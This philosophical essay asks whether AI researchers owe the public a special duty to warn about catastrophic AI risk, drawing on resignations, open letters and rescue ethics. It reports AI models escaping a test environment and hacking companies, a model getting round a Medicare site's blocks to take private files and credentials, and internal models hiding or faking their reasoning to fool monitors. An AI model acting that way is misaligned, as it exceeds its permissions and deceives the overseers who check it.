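# Do AI researchers have a special duty to warn the public? The possible grounds and what each demands

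## What would a special duty to warn be?

A duty to warn is a moral requirement to tell people of a danger they face. The question arises for AI researchers because a few companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at almost everything, and some of their own staff believe the result could be a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. If the danger is serious, the public has an obvious interest in hearing about it, but it is less clear that researchers have a special duty to warn them, one that a journalist or a well-read neighbour does not have.

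On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted the thread. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. He said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to reach superintelligence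 first.

Much of the thread concerned what other people believe. Coxon said that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tell the press a softer version of what they say in private. That same night Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), publicly agreed with him without resigning. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger's personal view was that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His decade runs to 2036, so his estimate supports Coxon's claim about what AI builders fear more than it supports Coxon's date. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team there, also agreed, and said that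 more senior employees tend to be more worried.

### Four questions in one resignation

At least four questions come up in this case, and an answer to one settles little about the others.

A permission to warn the public is weaker than a duty, because a researcher who only has permission does nothing wrong by staying silent. Permission is easy to grant in Coxon's case, because he gave away no secrets. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the label "whistleblower", the usual word for an insider who goes outside normal reporting lines to disclose wrongdoing or danger. He said he had revealed no company secrets and had only repeated in public what researchers tell each other. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports that in November he was still declining to break his confidentiality agreement,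 though he wished he could give the figures behind a chart that Anthropic had shown to investors. Other insiders have found it harder to get permission to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about risk, and in the Right to Warn letter of 2024, current and former staff of AI companies asked for protection if they spoke up.

Whether a researcher must speak is a harder question, and Coxon's thread does not quite answer it. He urged other lab researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down, but he did not say that those who keep quiet wrong anybody. The plainest claim to a duty came earlier, from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company Coxon left. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Amodei said that he and his colleagues see themselves as "having the duty to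 warn the world". His reason was that the world could be so good if everything goes right that he feels obligated to talk about what could go wrong. That is a respectable reason, but anyone who grasps the benefits and the risks could give it, and a duty that rests on the stakes alone would fall on a great many people who have never trained a model.

A duty to warn is separate from a duty to stop the work. Coxon quit and warned in one evening, but a researcher can also leave without telling the public anything, or warn and stay, as Hubinger did. A builder who knows that a scaffold is loose doesn't make the people walking underneath any safer by stopping work, and shouting to them doesn't fix the scaffold. He may well have to do both, but for different reasons. While Coxon was still at OpenAI, a friend had argued for stopping, telling him that pretraining could be dangerous for the world, but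 Coxon did not act on this.

Finally, a researcher might owe the warning to the public or to someone else, since the person owed a duty need not be the one who benefits from it. For example, a safety researcher might owe it to an employer, under contract, to report a dangerous result, with the public benefiting only indirectly. If the researcher owes the warning to the public, members of the public have a complaint of their own when they are not warned. Otherwise, the researcher may still have acted badly by staying silent, but members of the public lack standing to object.

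### General duties, special duties and grounds

Suppose a host makes a sauce with peanuts, and one of the guests is allergic to them. A second guest notices the jar on the kitchen counter. She and anyone else who saw it ought to say something. This is a general duty, because it applies to anybody in a position to help, whatever their history or job.

The host ought to speak up too, and he has a further reason to, because he made the sauce. He has a special duty, which is a duty a person has because of something particular to them, such as what they did, know, promised or gained. It comes on top of the general duty and makes two practical differences. The host cannot excuse his silence by pointing out that somebody else at the table might have spoken, and he probably has to go to more trouble. If the allergic guest has gone home with leftovers, the host should drive over to warn them, but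 it is less clear that the second guest must. If AI researchers have a special duty to warn, they are in the host's position. If they have only the second guest's duty, they owe the public the same warning as any equally well-placed outsider.

The two kinds of duty are hard to separate when knowledge is involved. What the second guest saw is particular to her, but it seems only to put her in a position to help. It is disputed whether knowing something can ever do more than that, and the answer matters a good deal for people who work with unreleased AI systems.

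A ground is the fact that makes a duty hold. If someone has a duty to repay fifty pounds, the ground is that they borrowed it, and without the loan they would have nothing to repay. A decent way to check a proposed ground is to imagine the fact away and see whether the duty goes too, but a person can have several duties to do the same thing. If a caterer had made the sauce, the host would still have to speak up if he knew about the peanuts, but no longer because he had put them there.

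Nearly all the duties in this area are pro tanto, which means that they count in favour of an act but that other duties, or the burden of acting, can outweigh them. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch is right to miss it if she has to drive an injured stranger to hospital, but she owes the friend a phone call because the promise still counts. Similarly, a researcher can have a duty to warn even if a promise of confidentiality sometimes outweighs it. When it does, the researcher can still have a related obligation, such as to say as much as the promise allows.

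### What counts as a warning

A warning, for these purposes, is a truthful public statement of a serious danger.

A warning can be truthful even if the disaster never happens. A man who smells gas should warn his neighbours even if an engineer later finds no leak, because what matters is the evidence he had at the time. Hubinger's figure of 10% leaves about a 90% chance that humanity gets through the decade, and if it does, he will not have misled anybody. Truthfulness does require speakers to say how sure they are. Amodei did this in the same 2025 interview when he gave a 20 or 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years, and said that his warnings would look silly if that happened. Overstatement is a fault, and it does harm if it frightens people for nothing. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions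 of armageddon irresponsible.

A warning that suits the speaker can still be true, so a self-interested motive gives listeners a reason to check the claim but gives the speaker no reason to withhold it. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of advertising the danger of their products to make the products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt.

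The statement also has to be public, meaning that the people at risk can hear it. A memo to one's manager is not a warning to the public, however alarming it is. A petition to the authorities is a borderline case. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an open letter of July 2026 that anyone could read but that was addressed to the US government. In it, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing development.

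Luck mostly determines how many people hear a warning. Coxon's post drew over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar complaint on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the gap partly to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's reach is therefore not evidence that he was more right than Sharma. A duty to warn could sensibly require an honest attempt to be heard, but it could hardly require that the warning go viral.

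A "serious" danger is one that threatens many people with death or comparable harm. Extinction qualifies even at modest probabilities, because a 10% chance of it amounts to about 800 million expected deaths.

None of this requires secrets, documents or a plan of action, and critics of Coxon wanted more or less all three. Fortune (2026) complained that he came without "receipts" and left the public no wiser about what to do. Axios called the insiders' warnings impossible to validate, but also said it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. These are fair complaints about how persuasive the warnings should be, but they don't show that Coxon and Hubinger failed to warn. The man who smells gas can warn people without carrying a meter. Still, a bare warning may fall short when the speaker could have said more without breaking a promise.

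The message was also not new. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If the public has had the warning for years, it is fair to ask what anyone still owes it. Coxon would answer candour, because he says the public has heard a milder version than the one that circulates inside the companies. Hubinger's reply supports Coxon on what insiders believe, but it is weaker support for the charge that executives say one thing in the press and another in private.

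### Four tests for a ground

A proposed ground supports a special duty to warn only if it does well on four tests.

1. Does it create a duty at all? Some facts make speaking permissible, or admirable, and leave silence blameless.
2. Whom does it cover? A ground that catches only the people who approve a release has no bearing on most researchers, and one that catches everybody who has read a survey gives us a general duty again.
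3. Does the researcher owe the duty to the public, or to an employer, a profession or their own conscience?
4. How much cost does it require a person to bear?

Coxon's case shows why the last of these needs care. He gave up his job, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his. He also had a stake in OpenAI. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that in November he called that stake "blood money" and said he was keeping it, then a few days later promised to give its whole value to AI safety organisations. One could think he owed the public only the post on X, or the post and the job, or all of it. A ground may support a duty to post a few honest sentences and still be far too weak to require giving up a fortune.

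### Four invented people

Reputations can affect how we judge real cases, so the four people below are hypothetical. Each believes, on reasonable evidence, that AI has at least a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, and none has said so in public.

The engineer keeps the largest training runs going at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI systems. She uses its models months before release, owns shares in it and has signed a confidentiality agreement. She has no say in what it trains, releases or discloses. Coxon was in much the same position before he resigned. A former colleague at OpenAI called him a "normal researcher", and hundreds of others would fit that description.

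The safety researcher works in the same building on the same terms, including shares. He tests models for dangerous behaviour and looks for ways to prevent it. He took the job to make a catastrophe less likely, and he has seen failures that outsiders have not. He can recommend a delay but cannot order one.

The professor has never worked for the developer, owns no shares in it, has signed nothing, and knows only what is public. But years ago she published a training method that the developer now uses in every model it builds.

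The chief executive decides what the developer trains, releases and tells the public. He has the largest personal stake of the four, he answers to a board and to investors, and newspapers print what he says. Unlike Amodei, he has never said he has a duty to warn anyone.

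## Does the duty of easy rescue already require a warning?

If a man walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though he will muddy his clothes. Singer used this example in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) to argue that people in rich countries must give far more to famine relief. Preventing serious harm to others with little sacrifice to oneself is called easy rescue. The duty to do so is general, because it doesn't depend on any connection between the man and the child. If this general duty requires a warning about AI, researchers ought to give one whether or not they also have a special duty.

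Singer gave two versions of his principle. On the strong version, a person must prevent something bad whenever she can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, which could require giving up most of her income. On the weak version, she must prevent something very bad when she can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), falls between the two. He held that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad if one can do so by making "only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice", as David Miller quotes him in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. Scanlon also took into account what a person had already given up in earlier rescues.

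Nobody has specified exactly how much sacrifice counts as moderate. In *What we owe to distant others*, Wenar (2003) points out that Scanlon's theory gives clear answers only at the extremes. A rich man should give some money to a destitute family at his door, but he need not give up his whole fortune to give them one more penny. In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry (2012) argues that we ordinarily need not make more than a moderate sacrifice, even to save a child dying in front of us. A duty of easy rescue could therefore require a researcher to write a few honest sentences, but it would need a lot of support from other grounds to require her to give up her career.

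Common law mostly imposes no general duty to rescue others, though there are exceptions for people such as parents. In a 1970 British case that Miller cites, the judge Lord Reid denied that merely happening to be near someone in danger creates a legal duty to help, but he allowed that there might be a moral one. Similarly, a researcher who stays silent may well break no law of rescue and still act wrongly.

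### From the pond to a warning

The online *Study Guide* to Singer's essay breaks his argument into four premises. A similar argument for warning the public would go like this:

1. There is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone, which would be very bad.
2. A researcher who warns the public makes this less likely.
3. The warning costs her little.
4. If a person can make something very bad less likely at little cost, she ought to do it.

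It follows that the researcher ought to warn the public.

The first premise can hold even if the danger is improbable. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Even if Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% were a thousand times too high, the risk would be one in 10,000, still far above Price's limit.

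The second premise is weaker. The man at the pond pulls the child out himself, whereas a warning works only if other people believe it and then find something useful to do. They can't step away from a misaligned AI as they could from a loose scaffold, but they can vote or press their governments to regulate. One researcher's post on X will probably have very little effect on that. It could even do harm, for example by persuading investors or governments that AI is so powerful that they must get it before anyone else does. In *Islands in a Sea of Obligation*, Schmidtz treats doubt about whether stepping in will do more harm than good as one of the obstacles to deriving wide duties from simple rescue cases.

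Whether the third premise is true depends on who gives the warning and how. Posting a few sentences takes an hour, but it is not an easy rescue for a researcher who might lose her pay and career over it.

The fourth premise goes further than Singer and Scanlon, who wrote about preventing something bad, not about making it less likely. This makes little difference when the chance of success is reasonable. The man at the pond must go in even if he has only a 50% chance of reaching the child in time, and probably even if he has one chance in a hundred. But if he had one chance in 100 million, few people would blame him for walking on. A chance that small can create a duty only if a great many people are in danger.

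### Eighty expected lives

Suppose that a warning from the engineer would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million, say from 10% to 9.999999%. There are about 8 billion people, and 8 billion divided by 100 million is 80, so her warning would save 80 lives on average. She will almost certainly make no difference, but there is a very small chance that she saves everyone. Still, if she could save 80 people by spending an afternoon on a blog post, she would need a very good excuse not to.

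Her warning can still have a positive expected benefit if there is some doubt about whether warnings help. If there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk by one in 100 million, and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected benefit falls from 80 lives to 16. At 50% each the expected benefit is zero, and if the warning is more likely to do harm, she ought to keep quiet. The figure of one in 100 million is also invented. Nobody has measured the real one, which could easily be a thousand times larger or smaller.

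Some philosophers would reject this calculation even if the figure were right, because they distrust tiny probabilities. In a case called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you with an astronomical reward. If the reward is large enough, even a minute chance that he is telling the truth makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet, but nearly everyone thinks it would be foolish. One response is probability discounting, which the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* as ignoring tiny probabilities in practical decisions. If one in 100 million is small enough to ignore, the expected number of lives saved by the engineer's warning is zero.

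Price argues that Pascal's mugging has little to do with AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. He is right about the probability of disaster. But the engineer needs to know how likely her own warning is to prevent the disaster, and that probability may well be tiny. His reply therefore supports the first premise but not the second.

Kosonen gives a better answer in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. She grants that it seems wrong to let very small probabilities of huge payoffs dictate what one does. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, she then imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a set of defences against it, each cheap and very unlikely to work. People who ignore tiny chances will launch none of the defences, even if launching all of them would almost certainly save the planet. The comparison with researchers' warnings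 holds only if a large number of warnings together would probably work.

Other philosophers object to adding up small benefits to many people. An online summary of Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* describes a choice between paying for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients and paying for AI safety research in a country of 100 million people. Each citizen has a one-in-a-million risk of dying from AI, and the research would halve it. The research would save 50 lives in expectation and the treatment only about ten, but the treatment would almost certainly save each patient, while the research would lower each citizen's risk of death by only one in two million. If we compare people's claims one at a time, each patient's claim to the treatment is much stronger than any citizen's claim to the research.

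On this view the engineer may owe nobody anything. Her warning lowers each person's risk of death by one in 100 million, which is roughly the risk of dying on a short drive. If a life is worth $10 million, that reduction is worth ten cents to each person, less than her afternoon is worth to her. This is hard to accept, because the same reasoning would excuse a chemist who could spend an afternoon stopping a leak that is certain to kill 80 people somewhere in the world. Before anyone knows who they are, each person's risk is only one in 100 million. But the chemist is sure to save 80 people, while the engineer will almost certainly save nobody, so for warnings the worry about tiny probabilities is the more serious of the two.

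### Other people at the pond

Thousands of other people could warn the public about AI, so the engineer could reasonably ask why she should. Singer answers that a passer-by has no less of a duty to save the child because other people are standing around the pond doing nothing. But he thought it matters what the others actually do. If everyone were giving £5 to famine relief and that was enough, nobody would have to give more. When most people are giving nothing, the fact that £5 each would be enough does not excuse anyone from giving more. Similarly, the silence of the engineer's colleagues does not excuse hers, but their warnings might leave her with less to do.

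The excuse that others have already acted is weaker for warnings than for rescues. Once somebody has pulled a drowning child out, a second rescuer is no use, but a second neighbour who says he smells gas makes the first more believable. The tenth researcher to speak could easily do more good than the first did, though the ten-thousandth probably would not.

Miller, by contrast, thinks that when several people could carry out a rescue, the duty belongs to the group, who must divide the work fairly, and each person owes the victims only a fair share. Suppose a lifeguard insists on finishing his sandwich while a bather drowns. Another swimmer may have a humanitarian duty to go in, but if she stays on the beach, the lifeguard, not she, has wronged the bather. On this account, the engineer owes at most her share of the warning. AI researchers have never divided up the work, so it is hard to say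 how large her share is, but signing a joint letter seems a fair guess.

Miller's account raises a bigger difficulty. He argues that victims have a right to be rescued only when they and the rescuer meet face to face, and normally only when they depend on that one person. He allows exceptions, such as a drone operator who is the only one able to see somebody in trouble. But the engineer will never meet most of the 8 billion people at risk, and plenty of others could warn them. If Miller is right, the duty of rescue gives the public no right to her warning and no complaint of its own if she stays silent. Singer thinks distance makes no difference, so in his view she ought to speak anyway.

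She might also say that one voice changes nothing. In January 1986 the engineer Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals for the space shuttle *Challenger*, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Price recounts that their managers at first recommended a delay, but then gave way under pressure from NASA. The shuttle exploded the next day and its crew of seven died. Boisjoly failed, but he came close, and his chance of success beforehand was far higher than one in 100 million. But unlike a researcher posting on X, he knew exactly what might break and when, and he was talking to people who could call off the launch. The business ethicist Richard De George held that people have a duty to blow the whistle only if they have a good prospect of success, and few researchers warning alone could be confident of that.

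### What a joint letter changes

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", released on 28 July 2026, AI company staff asked the US government to support tools for pacing development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

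Signing a joint letter carries much less risk for each person than speaking alone. Dario Amodei signed this one, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An employer can hardly fire an engineer for signing a letter it has endorsed. People can also see from the list of names that their colleagues share their worries. The staff behind an earlier letter about military AI had this in mind when they wrote that setting companies against each other only works "if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

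Even so, most staff did not sign the letter. thezvi reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's had signed. Signing may have felt riskier at some companies, but staff there may also have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

The public also has more reason to believe a joint warning, because a thousand worried engineers are less likely to be eccentrics than one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, who was struck that staff from bitterly rival companies agreed and thought that people should pay attention. Their rivalry matters because each company fears that if it slows down alone, it will lose ground to less cautious competitors. This is why Axios' *AI labs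 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would all do better by cooperating but cannot trust each other. A warning from one company's staff does little to solve this problem, but a request from staff at all of them for a way to slow down together might help.

If each signature lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, and the effects simply added up, the letter would save 90,720 expected lives and have about a one in 88,000 chance of preventing the disaster. That chance is small, but much harder to treat as zero than a single signature's. The effects probably don't simply add up, since a letter with five names might have achieved nothing and the last hundred names probably added little. There is also little evidence yet of what the letter achieved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that summer that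 "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but Axios ties the remark to his alarm at an incident earlier in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

A letter that a thousand people will sign is also likely to be vague. In comments reprinted by thezvi, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that this one understated the danger. He said that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that the signatories had reduced this to saying that a better future is "not guaranteed". He added that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. thezvi also thinks the letter understates the danger, but accepts this as necessary to get so many signatures.

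They may both be right. Someone who believes that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, but only signs the letter, has still not told the public what it most needs to know. But it is easy to say more. Some signatories published their own statements, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his that the world is in a "deadly race" and has to coordinate to slow down if it is to survive.

### Has the public heard enough?

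The public has already received many warnings about AI. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) describes a warning about AI's economic effects that more than 200 economists, researchers, executives and Nobel laureates published two weeks before "Pacing the Frontier". The duty of easy rescue doesn't require warning people who have already heard the warning and acted on it.

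However, most people probably haven't taken the warning about extinction to heart. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In the largest, participants thought AI much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They may be right, and being warned does not oblige anyone to agree. But people who doubt the danger could reasonably change their minds on hearing that AI researchers fear it. A researcher who has never said what she believes can therefore still give them some new evidence, though repeating the sentence from 2023 would add very little.

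Some critics think that talk of extinction does harm. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price reports that the editorial also suggested that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. If so, the second premise is doubtful, because the researcher's warning would make things worse for people whom AI harms now.

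Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments to test whether this kind of talk distracts people. Participants saw five headlines about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In one experiment, those headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten. This result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger experiment that followed.

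This is decent evidence that the warnings do not distract individual readers, at least not straight away. It is weaker evidence about ministers, editors and funders, who have limited time and money to divide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave out well-documented harms.

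The charge that extinction talk feeds hype is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps and finds each one doubtful. Critics have to show that the talk caused the investment in AI and that the investment drew attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear.

In any case, a researcher can meet much of this objection by warning carefully. She has to be honest anyway about how unsure she is of a catastrophe, and she can mention the harms AI does now in the same blog post. Price asks why people should not care about both.

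### Who has to speak

The duty of easy rescue is not special to researchers. If the engineer had left AI and opened a bakery, but had the same evidence and could reach as many people, this duty would require the same warning from her. Her job matters only because it makes the duty easier to meet, since people tend to believe insiders and she can sign letters that outsiders can't. *Reason for Rescue* proposes that the duty is limited by "unique dependence", where the person in danger depends on one particular rescuer. This could single out a researcher who alone had discovered a specific danger, but the four invented people hold a belief that thousands of others share. Miller's lifeguard does have a special duty, because he took a job that consists of rescuing people.

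The engineer should sign a letter like "Pacing the Frontier" if she agrees with it, and probably add a sentence or two giving her own estimate. The duty of easy rescue does not clearly require her to warn the public on her own if doing so would get her sacked, because losing her job is arguably more than a moderate sacrifice and her chance of changing anything is very small.

The safety researcher should do the same, and people may find him more credible because he tests models for these dangers. But if his employer sacked him for saying more, the public might also lose the work he does to make the catastrophe less likely. Even on Singer's strong version, this could count in favour of caution, since the work might matter as much as the warning. He should be careful with this excuse, though, because people easily overrate how much their own work matters.

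Only company staff could sign the letter, but the professor is free to write an article. Writing it would take her a weekend, she has no confidentiality agreement to break, and her university is unlikely to punish her. The duty of easy rescue therefore requires the professor to give a warning in her own name more clearly than it requires the engineer to, even though the engineer is running the dangerous training. This duty does not depend on the professor's old training method.

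The chief executive has the strongest duty of the four. One frank answer in an interview would probably reach more people than a hundred engineers could. His investors might dislike it, but Amodei has warned the public repeatedly and still runs Anthropic. But a film star with the same audience and equally good reasons for the same belief would owe the public just as much.

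## Does knowing about unreleased systems create a duty to speak?

Employees of AI companies can try models before release, sometimes for months, and they also hear about accidents and failed tests that nobody outside the company knows of. If knowing these things gives them a duty to speak, a film star with many followers doesn't share it, because she has access only to what the companies publish and release.

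### What insiders know

Employees know what unreleased models can do. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than the ones they have released. Outsiders hear about some of what these models can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. But a company has much more reason to announce a success like that than to announce something that went wrong.

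Employees also know about incidents in which a model does something harmful or unauthorised. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, and the public did not find out until late September.

Some employees know how well the safeguards work. To catch a model breaking rules, developers have relied on reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning, or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring it. An outsider who knew only that the companies monitor reasoning would trust the safeguard too much.

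Finally, employees know what their colleagues say in private, which is what most of Coxon's thread was about. This is the easiest knowledge to share, because sharing it requires no documents and reveals no trade secrets. It is also the weakest evidence of danger, since colleagues can all make the same mistake.

### A letter and a leak

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work, and how likely various harms are. The companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, though disclosure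 laws have since changed that a little. The signatories argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies.

The letter's signatories asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns, and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Some signatories appear to have been nervous about retaliation themselves, since six of the 13 withheld their names and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his. Three well-known AI professors, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

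The letter claims a right to warn, as its title suggests, and doesn't accuse employees who stay silent of wronging anybody. But one of its premises could support a duty. If staff are among the few people who can tell the public what is going on, their silence matters more than other people's.

On 24 November 2026 the public heard more about what staff were seeing, though only second hand. Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources said these models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

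Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but she named none of them and published no test data. A reader can't tell how many of them had used the models themselves, or how many of their colleagues would disagree. The companies' replies don't settle this either, though neither company denied in its reply that staff are worried. OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

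The article is therefore better evidence of what insiders believe than of what the models do. It gives some support to Coxon's claim that people inside the companies are gloomier than the public realises. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes the response of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Direct testimony would be more useful, because Congress could ask a named witness what she had seen and check her answers against the company's records.

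### The Medicare portal

The break-in in Australia is one of the few cases where we can measure the gap in knowledge in days. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. When a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of the model's requests, the model got round the blocks and retrieved private files.

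Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of Australian emails and text messages, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the website on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

For the first 55 days, it seems nobody had noticed, even at OpenAI. For the next 29 days, people at OpenAI knew but the Australians did not. The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last 14 days of delay. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and the prime minister's office heard nothing until 19 September. The agency's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

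The harm was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. But for 29 days people at OpenAI knew about a security hole in a government server. The government could have closed it, and probably nobody else could have told the government it was there.

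OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). That reason is understandable, but the email was still wrong on an important point. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials, such as passwords or keys. The company admitted in a later statement that the model had retrieved some (quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

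### Is the knowledge itself a ground?

Somebody at OpenAI ought to have told the Australians in August, but nobody could have had that duty in July, because nobody knew yet. Without the knowledge there would be no duty, so knowledge looks like a ground for it.

But other things pass this test too. If a child is drowning in deep water, a woman nearby who can swim ought to go in, and she would have no such duty if she couldn't swim. Yet she ought to save the child because he is drowning, not because she can swim. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls facts like her ability to swim enablers, because they allow something else to be a reason without being the reason themselves. Knowledge seems to work in a similar way. The second guest ought to mention the peanuts because the allergic guest could die, and seeing the jar only put her in a position to give the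 warning.

On this view insiders have the same duty of easy rescue as everybody else, but they can do more to fulfil it. A warning that a particular safeguard failed a particular test will probably change more minds than a general statement of worry, because other experts can examine it and ministers can ask the company about it. If such a warning were 1,000 times as effective as the engineer's blog post (an invented figure), it would lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, which amounts to 80,000 expected lives instead of 80. Insiders also have less excuse for leaving the job to somebody else, since hardly anybody else has the evidence.

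This could make the duty much stronger without making it special. If somebody leaked the test result to the film star and she had good reason to think it genuine, she ought to speak up too.

### The therapist and the police

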